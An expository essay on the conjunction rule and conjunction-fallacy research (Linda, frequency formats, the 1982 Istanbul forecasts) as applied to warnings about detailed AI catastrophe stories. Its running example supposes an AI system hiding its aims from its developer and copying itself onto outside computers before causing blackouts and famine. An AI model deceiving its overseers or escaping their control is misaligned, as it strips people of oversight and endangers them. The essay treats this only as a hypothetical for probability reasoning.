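# Logic and evidence behind warnings against detailed AI catastrophe stories

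## What the conjunction rule says and what the conjunction fallacy claims

The conjunction rule is the theorem of probability theory that two claims together are never more probable than either of them alone. The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two claims together to be more probable than one of them alone. The name also refers to the psychological claim that people make this mistake systematically. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence appeal to the rule and the fallacy, often together, when they warn against detailed stories of AI catastrophe. A proof supports the rule and experiments support the psychological claim, so a warning may depend on only one of them.

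An invented story makes four claims. An AI system hides its real aims from the company that trains it (Hiding). The system copies itself onto computers outside the company (Copying). From there it shuts down power grids on every continent (Blackout). Food supplies fail and more than half of humanity starves (Famine).

The story is this one route with all its details. The outcome is an AI system causing the death of more than half of humanity, by any route. If all four claims come true, the outcome does too, so the story entails the outcome. Two statements are nested when one entails the other.

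### The rule and its proof

Probability theory in its usual form starts from axioms that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) lists three in the elementary version. No probability is negative. A certainty has probability 1. If two statements cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. The proof of the conjunction rule needs only the axiom about negative numbers and the axiom about sums:

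1. A is true either with B or without B, and never both, so P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).
2. P(A and not B) is zero or more, so P(A) ≥ P(A and B).

By the conjunction rule, "the system hides its aims and copies itself" is at most as probable as "the system hides its aims". A story is likewise at most as probable as its outcome, because the story includes the outcome.

The two sides are equal exactly when P(A and not B) is zero, that is, when A already implies B. Adding "the company has trained an AI system" to Hiding does not lower its probability, because Hiding already requires it. In the draft chapter *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that adding detail to a story must make it less probable. This is true of every detail that the story does not already imply.

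The rule requires few assumptions. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) point out in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that it holds whether or not the claims are independent (meaning that the truth of one doesn't affect the probability of the other). It also holds in several alternatives to the standard probability calculus, including belief functions and possibility theory. Applying it to Hiding or Famine doesn't require numerical probabilities, only a ranking of claims as more or less probable.

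### What a detail costs

The size of the drop comes from a different formula. The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B|A), is the probability of B on the assumption that A is true. The usual definition is P(A and B) divided by P(A), provided that P(A) is above zero. Multiply both sides by P(A) and the result is the chain rule:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A)

The same step extends the rule to longer stories, with each new claim judged on the assumption that all the earlier ones have come true. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for the arithmetic, that Hiding has a probability of 40%, Copying has 50% given Hiding, Blackout has 5% given both, and Famine has 20% given all three. Multiplying these in turn lowers the story's probability from 40% to 20%, then to 1%, and finally to 0.2%, or one in 500.

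The famine step shows why each probability must be conditional on the steps before it. On its own, a famine that kills more than half of humanity is extremely improbable. But in the story, the power is already out on every continent, so adding the famine only reduces the running probability to a fifth of what it was. Multiplying by the famine's unconditional probability instead would give a far lower, incorrect answer.

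Further details can cost almost nothing or almost everything:

| Detail added to the four-claim story | Its probability, given the story | The story afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The company had trained an AI system | 100% | 0.2% |
| Some of the copies run on rented servers | 98% | 0.196% |
| The blackout begins on a Tuesday | 1 in 7 | 0.029% |
| The blackout begins at 3:14 on a Tuesday morning | 1 in 10,080 | 0.00002% |

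The number of details in a story is therefore a poor guide to how much they lower its probability. Adding ten claims, each 98% likely given everything before it, leaves the story with 82% of its earlier probability, while adding only that the catastrophe happens on a Tuesday leaves it with 14%.

The 98% and the 5% must come from outside the mathematics. The axioms give 1 to what is certain and 0 to what is impossible, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they leave the other starting probabilities open. The theorem implies that a detail lowers the probability of the story, but the claim that the reduction is large needs evidence about servers, power grids and companies.

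The chain rule is also stricter than the conjunction rule, because it requires numbers. Somebody could put Hiding at 40% and the four-claim story at 30% without violating the conjunction rule, even though their own conditional probabilities multiply to 0.2%. Tversky and Kahneman report a similar pattern in earlier experiments, where people generally gave conjunctions a higher probability than the product of the parts' probabilities, even when they did not rank the conjunction above one of its parts. So a person can greatly overrate a detailed story without committing the conjunction fallacy.

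The rule compares probabilities based on the same information, so a story can still change a reader's estimate of the outcome. A reader who had never thought about power grids may hear the four claims and reasonably raise the probability of the outcome from 3% to 5%, because the story describes a route the reader had overlooked. The rule then requires the reader to give the story itself a probability of no more than 5%.

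### The story and the outcome

Suppose now that there are 200 stories, each as detailed as the one about the blackout and each ending in the outcome. In one the system releases a pathogen, in another it provokes a nuclear war, in a third it takes over slowly through companies that it secretly controls. Suppose further that the stories are mutually exclusive, meaning that at most one of them can come true, and that each has a probability of 0.2%. The axiom about sums then gives

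200 × 0.2% = 40%

for the claim that one of them comes true, and the outcome is at least that probable. A person who hears any one of the 200 can say, quite correctly, that it will almost certainly not happen. The reply is just as correct for each of the others, and the outcome still stands at 40%.

The probabilities of the 200 stories can be added only if no two of the stories can both happen. A system might cause a blackout and release a pathogen in the same year, and a simple sum would count that case twice. If all 200 were the same story in different words, the probability that at least one happens would be 0.2%. Depending on the overlap, that probability can be anywhere from 0.2% to 40%. One way to prevent overlap is for each story to name a different cause as the one that killed the most people.

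Yudkowsky calls extinction "a disjunctive event", meaning that any of several causes could bring it about, including causes nobody foresaw. Such an event can be likely even if each path to it is unlikely. The same holds for survival. If extinction has a 40% probability, the other 60% might consist of 300 mutually exclusive stories in which humanity survives, again at 0.2% each. In one of these, the company notices the hidden aims in time, a regulator orders the system shut down, and the other companies copy the safeguard. That story is as improbable as the one about the blackout, but its improbability is no reason to think humanity won't survive.

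Under the conjunction rule, an outcome must be at least as probable as any story that includes it, but it can be far more probable. One common use of the rule goes beyond this by treating a story's low probability as evidence that the outcome is improbable. If a story has a probability of 0.2%, the outcome might have a probability of 0.3% or 90%, and only evidence about the other routes to that outcome can narrow the range.

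The other misuse is to prefer a short claim to a long story because it is shorter. Suppose a critic of the blackout story answers that AI companies will keep control of every system they build. The conjunction rule ranks two claims only when one entails the other, and the story contradicts the critic's claim, so the rule gives no ranking. Four claims that are each 90% likely given the earlier ones are 66% likely together, which is more probable than any single claim at 10%. The critic's one sentence also covers a great many systems. If there were 100 of them, each with a 99% chance of staying under control given that the earlier ones had, the chance that all of them stayed under control would be about 37%.

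A longer description can also be just as probable as a shorter one. "An AI system causes the death of more than half of humanity, whether through famine, disease or anything else" has the same probability as the sentence without the "whether" phrase. Added words lower the probability only if they rule something out, and such a phrase may rule out nothing.

### The psychological claim

The conjunction rule holds however people judge probabilities, but the conjunction fallacy is a claim about how they judge them. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people often judge probability by representativeness, meaning how well something fits a description or a familiar pattern, and that an added detail can improve the fit while lowering the probability.

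Their standard example opens with a short sketch: "Linda is 31 years old, single, outspoken and very bright." She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The subjects then ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable. Five were filler, such as that she was a primary school teacher or an insurance salesperson. The other three described her as an active feminist, as a bank teller, and as "a bank teller and ... active in the feminist movement".

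Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, yet 89% of 88 undergraduates ranked "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller". Writers on AI risk tend to quote this version, and Yudkowsky reprinted all eight statements with the 89% figure. Training in statistics made little difference. The share was 90% among 53 graduate and medical students who had taken at least one statistics course, and 85% among 32 doctoral students of decision science who had taken several advanced courses.

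Tversky and Kahneman found fairly direct evidence that resemblance drove these answers. They asked other undergraduates how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each group, and 85% ranked the feminist first, then the feminist bank teller, then the bank teller. Across the statements, average ranks for resemblance and for probability correlated at 0.98. When the experimenters dropped the sketch that "feminist" had matched and described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everybody obeyed the rule.

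Details could make a catastrophe story seem more probable in much the same way. "An AI system causes the death of more than half of humanity" describes no mechanism. The version with hidden aims, escaped copies and a blackout has a villain and a chain of causes, and it resembles films that many people have seen. Tversky and Kahneman gave the example of a lawyer who fills in a guessed motive, which makes the case more coherent but can only make it less probable. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, brought up Linda for this reason when criticizing a widely read scenario of AI takeover. The Linda result alone does not show whether people judge such stories as the students judged Linda. The experimenters designed their problems to provoke the error, and they wrote that their figures were not an unbiased estimate of how common it is.

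They also called an answer a "fallacy" only if most people who gave it would agree, after an explanation, that they had made a real error which they would probably have repeated, that the error was in their thinking and not just a misunderstanding of the question, and that they should have known better.

The psychologists Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) argue in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* that "probable" in everyday speech also means "plausible" or "credible", so students who favoured the feminist bank teller may have given a sensible answer to a question the experimenters had not meant to ask. Critics also point out that far fewer people make the mistake when asked "how many out of 100?" instead of "how probable?", which suggests that the original result depended a lot on how the question was phrased.

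Hertwig and Gigerenzer raise a further doubt, which also applies to the conjunction rule itself. Some statisticians hold that probability theory is only about repeated events. An AI catastrophe happens once or not at all, so on their view its probability would have no meaning. A reader who agrees with them can put the rule in terms of bets. One ticket pays $10 if the outcome comes about by any route, and another pays $10 only if it comes about through Hiding, Copying, Blackout and Famine. Whenever the second ticket pays, the first does too, and sometimes only the first pays. Nobody should pay more for the second ticket, whatever they think of the word "probability".

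Some warnings against detailed catastrophe stories depend only on the conjunction rule, while others also depend on evidence that people commit the conjunction fallacy. Suppose all 88 undergraduates had ranked "bank teller" as more probable than "feminist bank teller", and every later experiment had found the same. The advice never to give the blackout story a higher probability than the outcome would still be sound, because the rule's proof doesn't depend on how people judge probabilities. But the advice to lower one's first estimate of the blackout story's probability, because its details have probably inflated that estimate, would need some other evidence of inflation.

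## The Linda experiment after its critics

The Linda result is the best-known evidence that added details raise a claim's judged probability. Psychologists have been rewording the experiment since 1983 to see how much of its 89% error rate remains.

Tversky and Kahneman themselves began rewording the problem by cutting the eight statements to two, "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller", and 85% of 142 undergraduates still picked the feminist bank teller as more probable. They then changed the plain option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", which makes it hard to miss that this option includes feminist bank tellers, and 57% of 75 students still rated the feminist bank teller higher. Training in statistics had made little difference with the list of eight, but it helped when people rated only the two original statements on a nine-point scale. On that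 test, 82% of 119 undergraduates broke the conjunction rule, against 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses.

### Asking for counts

The error rate fell most when experimenters asked people how many instead of how probable. Tversky and Kahneman found this first, using a question about a health survey of adult men in British Columbia rather than the Linda problem. They asked students what percentage of the men had had a heart attack, and what percentage both were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Most students gave the higher figure to the second question, although every man it covers is also covered by the first. Other students read that the survey had 100 participants and estimated how many fell into each group, and far fewer of them made the mistake. When students also estimated the number of men over 55 before estimating the combined group, the rate fell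 to 11% of 360.

Klaus Fiedler repeated the comparison in 1988 with seven problems, including Linda's. Hertwig and Gigerenzer, who report Fiedler's results, ran their own version in 1999. They described an opinion poll of 200 women who all fitted Linda's sketch and asked how many were bank tellers and how many were bank tellers active in the feminist movement. A comparison group read about the same poll, learned that the pollsters had picked Linda at random from the 200 women, and estimated probabilities for her alone. Jones, Jones and Frisch had found in 1995 that asking for frequencies made almost no difference, but Hertwig and Gigerenzer could not tell whether that study had asked for counts or percentages.

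| Experiment | Broke the rule when asked for probabilities or percentages | Broke the rule when asked for frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, health survey | 65% | 25% |
| Fiedler, average of seven problems | 73% | 23% |
| Jones, Jones and Frisch, average of two problems | 85% | 81% |
| Hertwig and Gigerenzer, poll of 200 women | 67% | 13% |

Tversky and Kahneman thought that counting reduces errors because it helps people picture the smaller group inside the larger one. Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought it does so simply because "how many" has a clearer meaning than "probable". Their 67% result favours their explanation, since those students had the same 200 women to picture and still went wrong. Another of their tests also supports it. Students read only about Linda, imagined an unstated number of women like her and estimated how many were bank tellers, and only 16% of the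 25 students broke the rule.

The health survey is harder for Hertwig and Gigerenzer to explain. "What percentage of the men surveyed" doesn't contain the word "probable" and concerns a definite group of men, yet 65% of the students got it wrong. These students had not simply taken the second question to mean "of the men over 55, what percentage have had a heart attack?" Tversky and Kahneman put that question to 55 other students, whose average answer was 59%, while the students who had broken the rule gave an average of 45% on the second question.

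Part of the drop is also unrelated to frequencies. People rank statements in the standard Linda problem but estimate numbers in the count version. In the experiments that Hertwig and Gigerenzer review, people who estimate break the conjunction rule about 30 percentage points less often than people who rank. They put the total gap between ranked probabilities and estimated counts at about 70 points for Linda, so the change from ranking to estimating may account for nearly half of it.

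In the health survey and the poll of 200 women, every student judged both the larger group and the smaller one. Kahneman and Tversky argued in 1996 that seeing the two side by side was what helped. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman tested this idea in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001). One group of students estimated how many women like Linda were bank tellers and how many were "bank tellers and active feminists", and most of them followed the conjunction rule. Two other groups each saw only one of those descriptions, alongside "high school teachers". The average estimate was then significantly higher for bank tellers and active feminists than for bank tellers.

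Ralph Hertwig replied that "bank tellers and active feminists" can mean everybody who is one or the other, as "we invited friends and colleagues" does. Separate groups of 30 students in Munich estimated the numbers among 1,000 women like Linda. Their average estimates were 132 for bank tellers, 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", and 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement".

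Mellers and colleagues retested the clearer wordings, again using separate groups and asking for counts. When the questionnaire also asked about at least one other category of women, such as high school teachers, the feminist bank tellers again got the higher average. When each student saw one description with nothing to compare it with, the effect remained for the ambiguous "and" but disappeared for the clearer wordings.

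In 2021 Subramanya Chandrashekar, Gilad Feldman and colleagues published a preregistered replication of this work with about 1,000 participants, having fixed their methods and analysis before collecting the data. They found the effect for Linda but not for the other character they tested, a rebellious college dropout named James. They found no support for the idea that the ambiguity of "and" explains the effect.

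### What "probable", "bank teller" and "and" meant to the students

Hertwig and Gigerenzer studied what people understand by "probable" by giving 18 Munich students the Linda problem in German, then asking them to explain the word to an imaginary person who didn't know it. Only seven of the students' 39 paraphrases had a mathematical meaning, such as frequency or percentage. The most common paraphrase was "possibility". Of the 15 students who had broken the conjunction rule, 12 gave no mathematical paraphrase.

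Hertwig and Gigerenzer explain this with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which listeners assume that whatever a speaker tells them is relevant. Nobody needs the sketch of Linda to answer the purely mathematical question of whether bank tellers outnumber feminist bank tellers. The students therefore look for a question that the sketch helps answer, such as which description suits her best.

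If that is right, letting students use the sketch for something else first should reduce the error. In an experiment in Salzburg, some students rated how well Linda matched each category before ranking the probabilities. Of these, 59% broke the rule, compared with 88% of those who skipped the rating task. Among students who thought aloud as they worked, the shares were 27% with the rating task and 82% without it.

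The recordings suggest that logic explains less of the drop than it might seem to. Sixteen students who thought aloud after the rating task ranked the feminist bank teller last. Five of them mentioned that feminist bank tellers are a subset of bank tellers. Seven reasoned that a feminist wouldn't be a bank teller at all, a guess about careers that happens to produce the correct ranking.

The plain option is also ambiguous, because a listener who hears "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" may take it to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Dulany and Hilton (1991), in *Conversational Implicature, Conscious Representation, and the Conjunction Fallacy*, argue that an answer counts as a fallacy only if the person understood "bank teller" to include feminists. Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, estimates from several studies that 20 to 50% of people take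 it to exclude them. Another 10 to 20% seem to hear the "and" as an "if", so that the longer statement becomes "if Linda is a bank teller, then she is active in the feminist movement". That sentence doesn't claim that she is a bank teller, so someone can rate it more probable than "Linda is a bank teller" without breaking any rule of probability.

*Debating the conjunction fallacy* (Collins, 2019) reprints Yudkowsky's answer to the "not a feminist" reading. He argues that most bank tellers are probably not active feminists, even among those who protested as students, so "bank teller but not a feminist" should still rank above "feminist bank teller". This works only if the students who ranked the statements agreed with him about bank tellers who resemble Linda, and they may reasonably have thought that most such women would be feminists.

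Tversky and Kahneman had better evidence against that reading in a study of 103 practising internists. One problem described a 55-year-old woman with a blood clot in the lung and asked the doctors to rank symptoms by the probability that they would be "among the conditions experienced by the patient". Partial paralysis is very unusual in such a patient, while shortness of breath is typical. Across five problems of this type, an average of 91% of the doctors ranked the combination of an unusual symptom and a typical one as more probable than the unusual symptom alone. Tversky and Kahneman had reminded the doctors in the instructions that a patient could have several of the conditions. Afterwards they asked 62 of the doctors whether they had assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one, and 60 said they had not.

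In a similar test in 1980, Tversky and Kahneman asked 93 people to suppose that the tennis champion Björn Borg reached the next Wimbledon final. Of these, 72% ranked "Borg will lose the first set but win the match" as more likely than "Borg will lose the first set". Another 56 students saw possible results set by set and marked which statements each result would make true. Almost all of them counted a match that Borg won after losing the first set as a case of losing the first set, which is the reading the conjunction rule requires. This check shows how people normally read the statements, but some of the original 93 may have read them differently.

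Later experimenters built the clarification into the question. In *The conjunction fallacy*, Tentori, Bonini and Osherson (2004) added an option to clarify whether people who favour a conjunction are really making an error. If the list includes "bank teller and not a feminist" as well as "bank teller", a reader has little reason to think the two mean the same. Costello and Watts (2016), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, count this work among the studies that confirmed the effect.

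The argument then moved to the meaning of "and". Hertwig, Benz and Krauss returned to its ambiguity in 2008, and Tentori and Crupi replied in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again* (2012), citing the added option. That option helps most against the "not a feminist" reading. The original sentence about Linda offers some defence against the "one or the other" reading. "Bank tellers and feminists" can describe a mixed crowd, but "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" describes one woman and would be an odd way to say that she is either.

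### Bets, payment and discussion

A bet can avoid the word "probable" altogether, and Tversky and Kahneman devised one that also has no "and". A die has four green faces and two red ones, and somebody rolls it 20 times. The player chooses a sequence and wins $25 if it turns up on successive rolls. With G for green and R for red, the choices were:

1. RGRRR
2. GRGRRR
3. GRRRRR

The sequence GRGRRR is RGRRR with an extra G in front, so it can't turn up unless RGRRR does. The chance of winning is about 12% with RGRRR and about 8% with GRGRRR. But GRGRRR contains a larger share of greens and so looks more like what this die would produce. Among 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose GRGRRR, as did 62% of the others, who only imagined the payment.

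The psychologist R. R. Macdonald suggested that players may have thought they were betting on the number of greens and reds, not their order. On that reading, according to Hertwig and Gigerenzer, the probability is 4.1% for one green and four reds in five rolls and 8.2% for two greens and four reds in six rolls, so GRGRRR would be the right choice. The instructions do say that the chosen sequence must appear on successive rolls, so this would be a careless reading, but nobody asked the players how they had understood the bet.

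Informal interviews suggested the simpler explanation that few of the players had noticed that one sequence contained the other. When Tversky and Kahneman gave 88 other students a written argument for each choice, 76% accepted the correct one. In the Linda problem, an equally explicit argument persuaded only 35% of 58 students. People may therefore break the conjunction rule either because they don't notice that one event includes the other, as with the die, or because they notice but don't treat it as decisive, as with Linda.

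Paying real money made no visible difference in the die problem, but little was at stake. The wrong choice lowered the chance of winning the $25 prize by about four percentage points, an average loss of about $1.10. In the Linda problem, asking 60 students which statement they would bet on to win $10 lowered the error rate to 56%.

Betting reduced the error less in two later studies. Sides, Osherson and colleagues, in *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy* (2002), used clearly worded conjunctions and found that people broke the conjunction rule as often when they bet as when they judged probability. Bonini, Tentori and Osherson, in *A Different Conjunction Fallacy* (2004), discouraged the "bank teller but not a feminist" reading in a betting task and still found frequent violations. According to Costello and Watts, both sets of experiments used bets on unique future events. Such bets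 are closer to forecasts of AI catastrophe than questions about a die or a personality sketch are.

Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin retested the Linda problem in 2010 and found that modest payments lowered the error rate well below the original figures. Letting people consult each other lowered it much further, particularly in groups of three. Tversky and Kahneman had held a discussion with 24 doctors, but only after the doctors had answered. Most seemed surprised and dismayed at their mistake, and none defended it. Their reaction supports calling the answer an error, but it doesn't show whether talking beforehand would have prevented the mistake.

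### The error as noise in sound reasoning

Yudkowsky wrote that the conjunction fallacy "ranks among the best replicated" biases because critics have questioned it so often. But its frequency varies with the events being judged. Costello and Watts cite an experiment by Fisk and Pidgeon (1996) in which up to 85% of people committed it for some pairs of events and as few as 10% for others.

They also argue that resemblance can't be the whole explanation. In experiments by Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen (1991), people broke the conjunction rule just as often in questions about aliens on imaginary planets, for whom they had no stereotype. They also broke it when a statement combined facts about two unrelated people, such as Linda being a feminist and a man called Bill playing jazz, which no single person could resemble. The error rate depended on how probable the two parts were.

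In the model that Costello and Watts propose, people reason correctly from unreliable memories. To judge how probable an event is, a person recalls a sample of past episodes and counts how many contained it. With a small probability d, the person misreads an episode, either counting an event that wasn't there or missing one that was. If the true probability is P, the share counted correctly is (1 − d) × P and the share counted by mistake is d × (1 − P). The average estimate is their sum:

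(1 − 2d) × P + d

Misreading pulls estimates towards 50%. When the misreading rate d is 10%, an event with a true probability of 10% gets an average estimate of 18%, and one at 90% gets 82%. Individual estimates scatter around these averages, so when two averages are close, the estimates often fall in the wrong order.

Another version of the heart-attack question shows how this could work. Tversky and Kahneman asked whether it was more probable that a randomly chosen Mr. F. had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. Of 115 students, 58% chose the second answer. When the man over 55 was a different man, Mr. G., only 29% of 90 students made the mistake.

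Suppose that 10% of men have had a heart attack, that 30% are over 55, and that 80% of the men who have had a heart attack are over 55. The chance that Mr. F. has had a heart attack and is over 55 is then 8%, while the chance that Mr. F. has had a heart attack and Mr. G. is over 55 is only 3%. With d at 10%, the average estimates are 18% for the heart attack alone, 16.4% for the version with one man and 12.4% for the version with two. Random scatter will therefore push the estimate for the combination above the estimate for the heart attack alone much more often in the version with one man.

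Scatter alone can't push the error rate above one half, because the average estimate for the combination still lies below the average for the part. It therefore can't explain the 58% for Mr. F. or the 85% for Linda. Costello and Watts deal with this by slightly extending the model. One extension that would work is a higher misreading rate for combinations, which are more complicated to check. If the rate is 15% for combinations and 10% for single events, the average estimate that Mr. F. is over 55 and has had a heart attack becomes 20.6%, above the 18% for the heart attack alone. The average for the version with Mr. G. becomes 17.1%, still below 18%.

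The model also makes a prediction unrelated to the fallacy. A person's estimates for A and for B should, on average, add up to the same total as their estimates for "A and B" and for "A or B". The laws of probability make the two totals equal, and the errors cancel if the misreading rate is the same for all four estimates. Costello and Watts found average differences very close to zero. A rival theory, in which people take a weighted average of the two probabilities, makes the same prediction, so the result doesn't favor either theory.

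This account changes the possible basis for a warning about detailed stories. With d at 10%, a catastrophe story with a true probability of 0.2% would get an average estimate of about 10%, but so would any other very improbable claim, however plainly worded. A story in which humanity survives by one particular chain of events would be exaggerated just as much. The basic model gives reason to distrust a claim only for being very improbable, not for being vivid or detailed. By the same reasoning, people would underestimate the probability of nearly certain claims. It is also unclear how the model applies to AI catastrophe, since nobody remembers any such episodes to sample.

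### Whether a single event has a probability

Gigerenzer has a deeper objection, which rewording the question would not answer. It starts from some statisticians' strict view that only repeated events have probabilities, and that a probability is the share of cases in a long series, such as the proportion of die rolls that come up green. Linda is one woman who either is a bank teller or isn't, so on this view there is no probability that she is one. Gigerenzer thinks the laws of probability apply to statements about single events only in well-defined circumstances, and that the conjunction rule, when applied to one event, is "not a general norm for sound reasoning".

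We can easily supply a series for Linda by imagining 200 women like her. It is much harder to find one for an AI catastrophe, which nobody can repeat under the same conditions. If the strict view is right, neither the 0.2% for the blackout story nor the 40% for the outcome is a probability, and "The story is never more probable than the outcome" would compare two quantities that don't exist. The warning that rests only on the theorem would then fail, as would the one that rests on experiments and every percentage offered by people who expect AI to go well.

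Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that most people would follow the rule if asked whether somebody is more likely to die within a week or within a year. Gigerenzer's counterexample is a patient already on the verge of death. A sensible person might well answer "within a week", taking the choice to be between this week and the rest of the year. But the example concerns what the question means. Once both speakers agree that "within a year" includes this week, dying within a week cannot be more likely than dying within a year.

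The usual reply to the strict view is a betting argument that the philosopher Frank Ramsey set out in 1926. Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018) summarize it in *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*. The odds at which a person would bet on an event measure their degree of belief in it, even if the event can happen only once. Anyone whose odds break the laws of probability can be led into a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

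Suppose that Ann values the $10 ticket on the blackout story at $3 and the $10 ticket on the outcome at $2, and will buy or sell at those prices. A trader sells her the story ticket for $3 and buys an outcome ticket from her for $2, which leaves her $1 down. Three things can then happen:

- **No catastrophe.** Neither ticket pays, and Ann has lost $1.
- **A catastrophe as in the story.** She collects $10 on one ticket and pays out $10 on the other, and has lost $1.
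- **A catastrophe by another route.** She pays out $10, collects nothing, and has lost $11.

The argument assumes nothing about long series, which is why it also covers events that happen once.

Ann may refuse to bet, and nobody could collect on the bet after most of humanity has starved, but the same reasoning applies to choices that people can't avoid. Suppose a government can build one of two shelters at the same price. One protects people only if the catastrophe unfolds as in the blackout story, and the other protects them just as well in that case and in every other. The second is at least as good however events turn out, and people can see this without the concept of probability. This comparison is enough to rank a story below its outcome, but it doesn't provide the 0.2% or the 40%. A person who rejects both single-event probabilities and betting odds can't use the multiplication of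 stages either.

Maguire and colleagues accept that probability theory works for dice but doubt that the conjunction rule governs most everyday judgments, because people expect to learn from what happens. Four heads in a row might suggest a biased coin, while four heads followed by two tails looks more ordinary. They propose a measure of "subjective likelihood", based on how little an event would surprise people, and prove that a conjunction can score higher on it than one of its parts. In their experiments, the conjunction effect weakened when they rephrased the questions to remove the possibility of learning, which supports their proposal to some extent.

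The critics' proof doesn't justify betting on a conjunction over one of its parts. A ticket on four heads in the first four tosses wins whenever a ticket on four heads followed by two tails wins. Tversky and Kahneman made the same point in 1983 about a tennis champion. Hearing that the champion lost the first set is more surprising than hearing that the champion lost the first set but won the match, yet it would be absurd to bet on the second outcome over the first. People may often be judging surprise when asked about probability, which would be a reason to correct their answers before acting on them.

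### The reader of one long story

Someone who reads a single story of AI catastrophe sees no counts and usually no bare statement of the outcome to compare it with, so the conditions that reduced the error most are missing. The error rates of 13% in the poll of 200 women and 36% among trained graduate students both come from people who saw the nested statements together.

In a separate-groups version of the Linda problem, Tversky and Kahneman showed each person either "bank teller" or "feminist bank teller" among the same five filler statements. Undergraduates gave the feminist bank teller an average rank of 3.3 and the bank teller 4.4, where 1 is the most probable. Doctoral students of decision science gave 3.1 and 4.3, so their advanced training in statistics did not prevent the effect here. Tversky and Kahneman explain that even an expert who sees one statement can hardly check whether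 a narrower version would have seemed more probable. They thought this design might reflect everyday reasoning more realistically than showing people both statements.

Another of their separate-groups experiments used material closer to a story. Students read about Mr. P., a meek importer with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, and ranked possible findings by probability. For some, the list included "Mr. P. killed one of his employees." For others, that statement added that he did it to keep the employee from going to the police. In the first group, 23% thought the killing more probable than that Mr. P. was a drug addict. In the group given the motive, 50% did.

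Gigerenzer doesn't count such results as fallacies, because each person judged one statement and so nobody contradicted themselves. That is a fair point about the word "fallacy", but a reader can overrate a story without contradicting anything. Hertwig raises a more serious doubt about the method, warning that comparisons between separate groups can lead to absurd conclusions. He cites a paper by Michael Birnbaum on how to show in this way that 9 is greater than 221. People who judge a number by itself choose their own standard of comparison, and 9 is large beside other single digits. Tversky and Kahneman's students did have a common standard in the five filler statements, but experiments by Mellers and colleagues suggest that such fillers may help to produce the effect.

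The effect vanished when those later students saw only one clearly worded description, the condition that looks most like reading a single story. But they were giving counts, and Hertwig left open whether the same would happen with probabilities. They also judged a single phrase, whereas an AI takeover scenario may run to many pages and present each event as the cause of the next. The closest match among the early experiments is a forecast that some people judged with a cause attached and others without one, as when professional forecasters in 1982 considered a Russian invasion of Poland.

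## Experts who judged nested forecasts: Poland in 1982 and surveys of AI researchers

In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman collected forecasts from 115 people at the Second International Congress on Forecasting in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts from industry, universities and research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability of "a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the USA and the ..." in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of "a Russian invasion of Poland, and a complete suspension" of those relations in the same year.

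Relations could break with or without an invasion of Poland, so the two events together can't be more probable than the break alone. Yet the forecasters who judged the break alone gave it an average probability of 0.14%, while those who judged the invasion and the break together gave 0.47%. Both averages are geometric means (the nth root of the product of a group's n answers), which keep a few high answers from dominating. By Tversky and Kahneman's test, chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time.

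They used the same design for a second forecast at the congress and for several forecasts judged by 245 undergraduates in British Columbia. Nobody saw both versions of a forecast.

| Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | Break in US–Soviet relations: 0.14% | Invasion of Poland and the break: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | 30% drop in US oil consumption: 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices and the drop: 0.36% |
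| Students | Flood in North America that drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | California earthquake that causes such a flood: 3.1% |

Tversky and Kahneman think people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to happen. Suppose a forecaster believes an invasion would lead to a break in diplomatic relations 40% of the time. That 40% comes to mind first and acts as an anchor, which keeps the final estimate too high even if the forecaster knows an invasion is improbable.

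### Objections that change when nobody sees both versions

Critics of the Linda problem argue that people who see "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" take it to mean "bank teller who isn't a feminist". That can't have happened in Istanbul, because the forecasters who judged the break in relations saw no second option and so had no reason to take it to mean a break without an invasion. They also chose from nine percentages, ranging from "less than .01%" to "50% or more", so it's unlikely that many of them took "probability" to mean "plausibility". The percentages also weaken the comparison with Birnbaum's experiment, in which one group rated 9 as larger than another group rated 221, because 0.5% means the same to both groups of forecasters.

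Some forecasters may have misread "and" as "if", which could account for a good part of the result, but probably not all of it. Gigerenzer estimated that 10 to 20% of people hear the "and" in the Linda problem this way. A forecaster in Istanbul who did so would have judged how likely a break in relations was if Russia invaded, and might well have answered 25%. If 15% of the second group did this and everybody else answered 0.14%, the group's geometric mean would be 0.30%, about halfway to the 0.47% that Tversky and Kahneman found. Explaining the whole gap would require 23% of the group to misread the question. The calculation also assumes that the other forecasters rated the invasion and the break together as highly as the first group rated the break alone, which makes sense only if they thought relations would break for no other reason.

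No forecaster gave both estimates, so none of them contradicted themselves. A forecaster who had seen both versions might well have noticed that one included the other. The contradiction is between the two groups' estimates, and it is evidence of error only if the groups had similar knowledge and beliefs. Relations were not broken off in 1983, but that doesn't show whether 0.14% or 0.47% was the better estimate.

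### Insurance against terrorism

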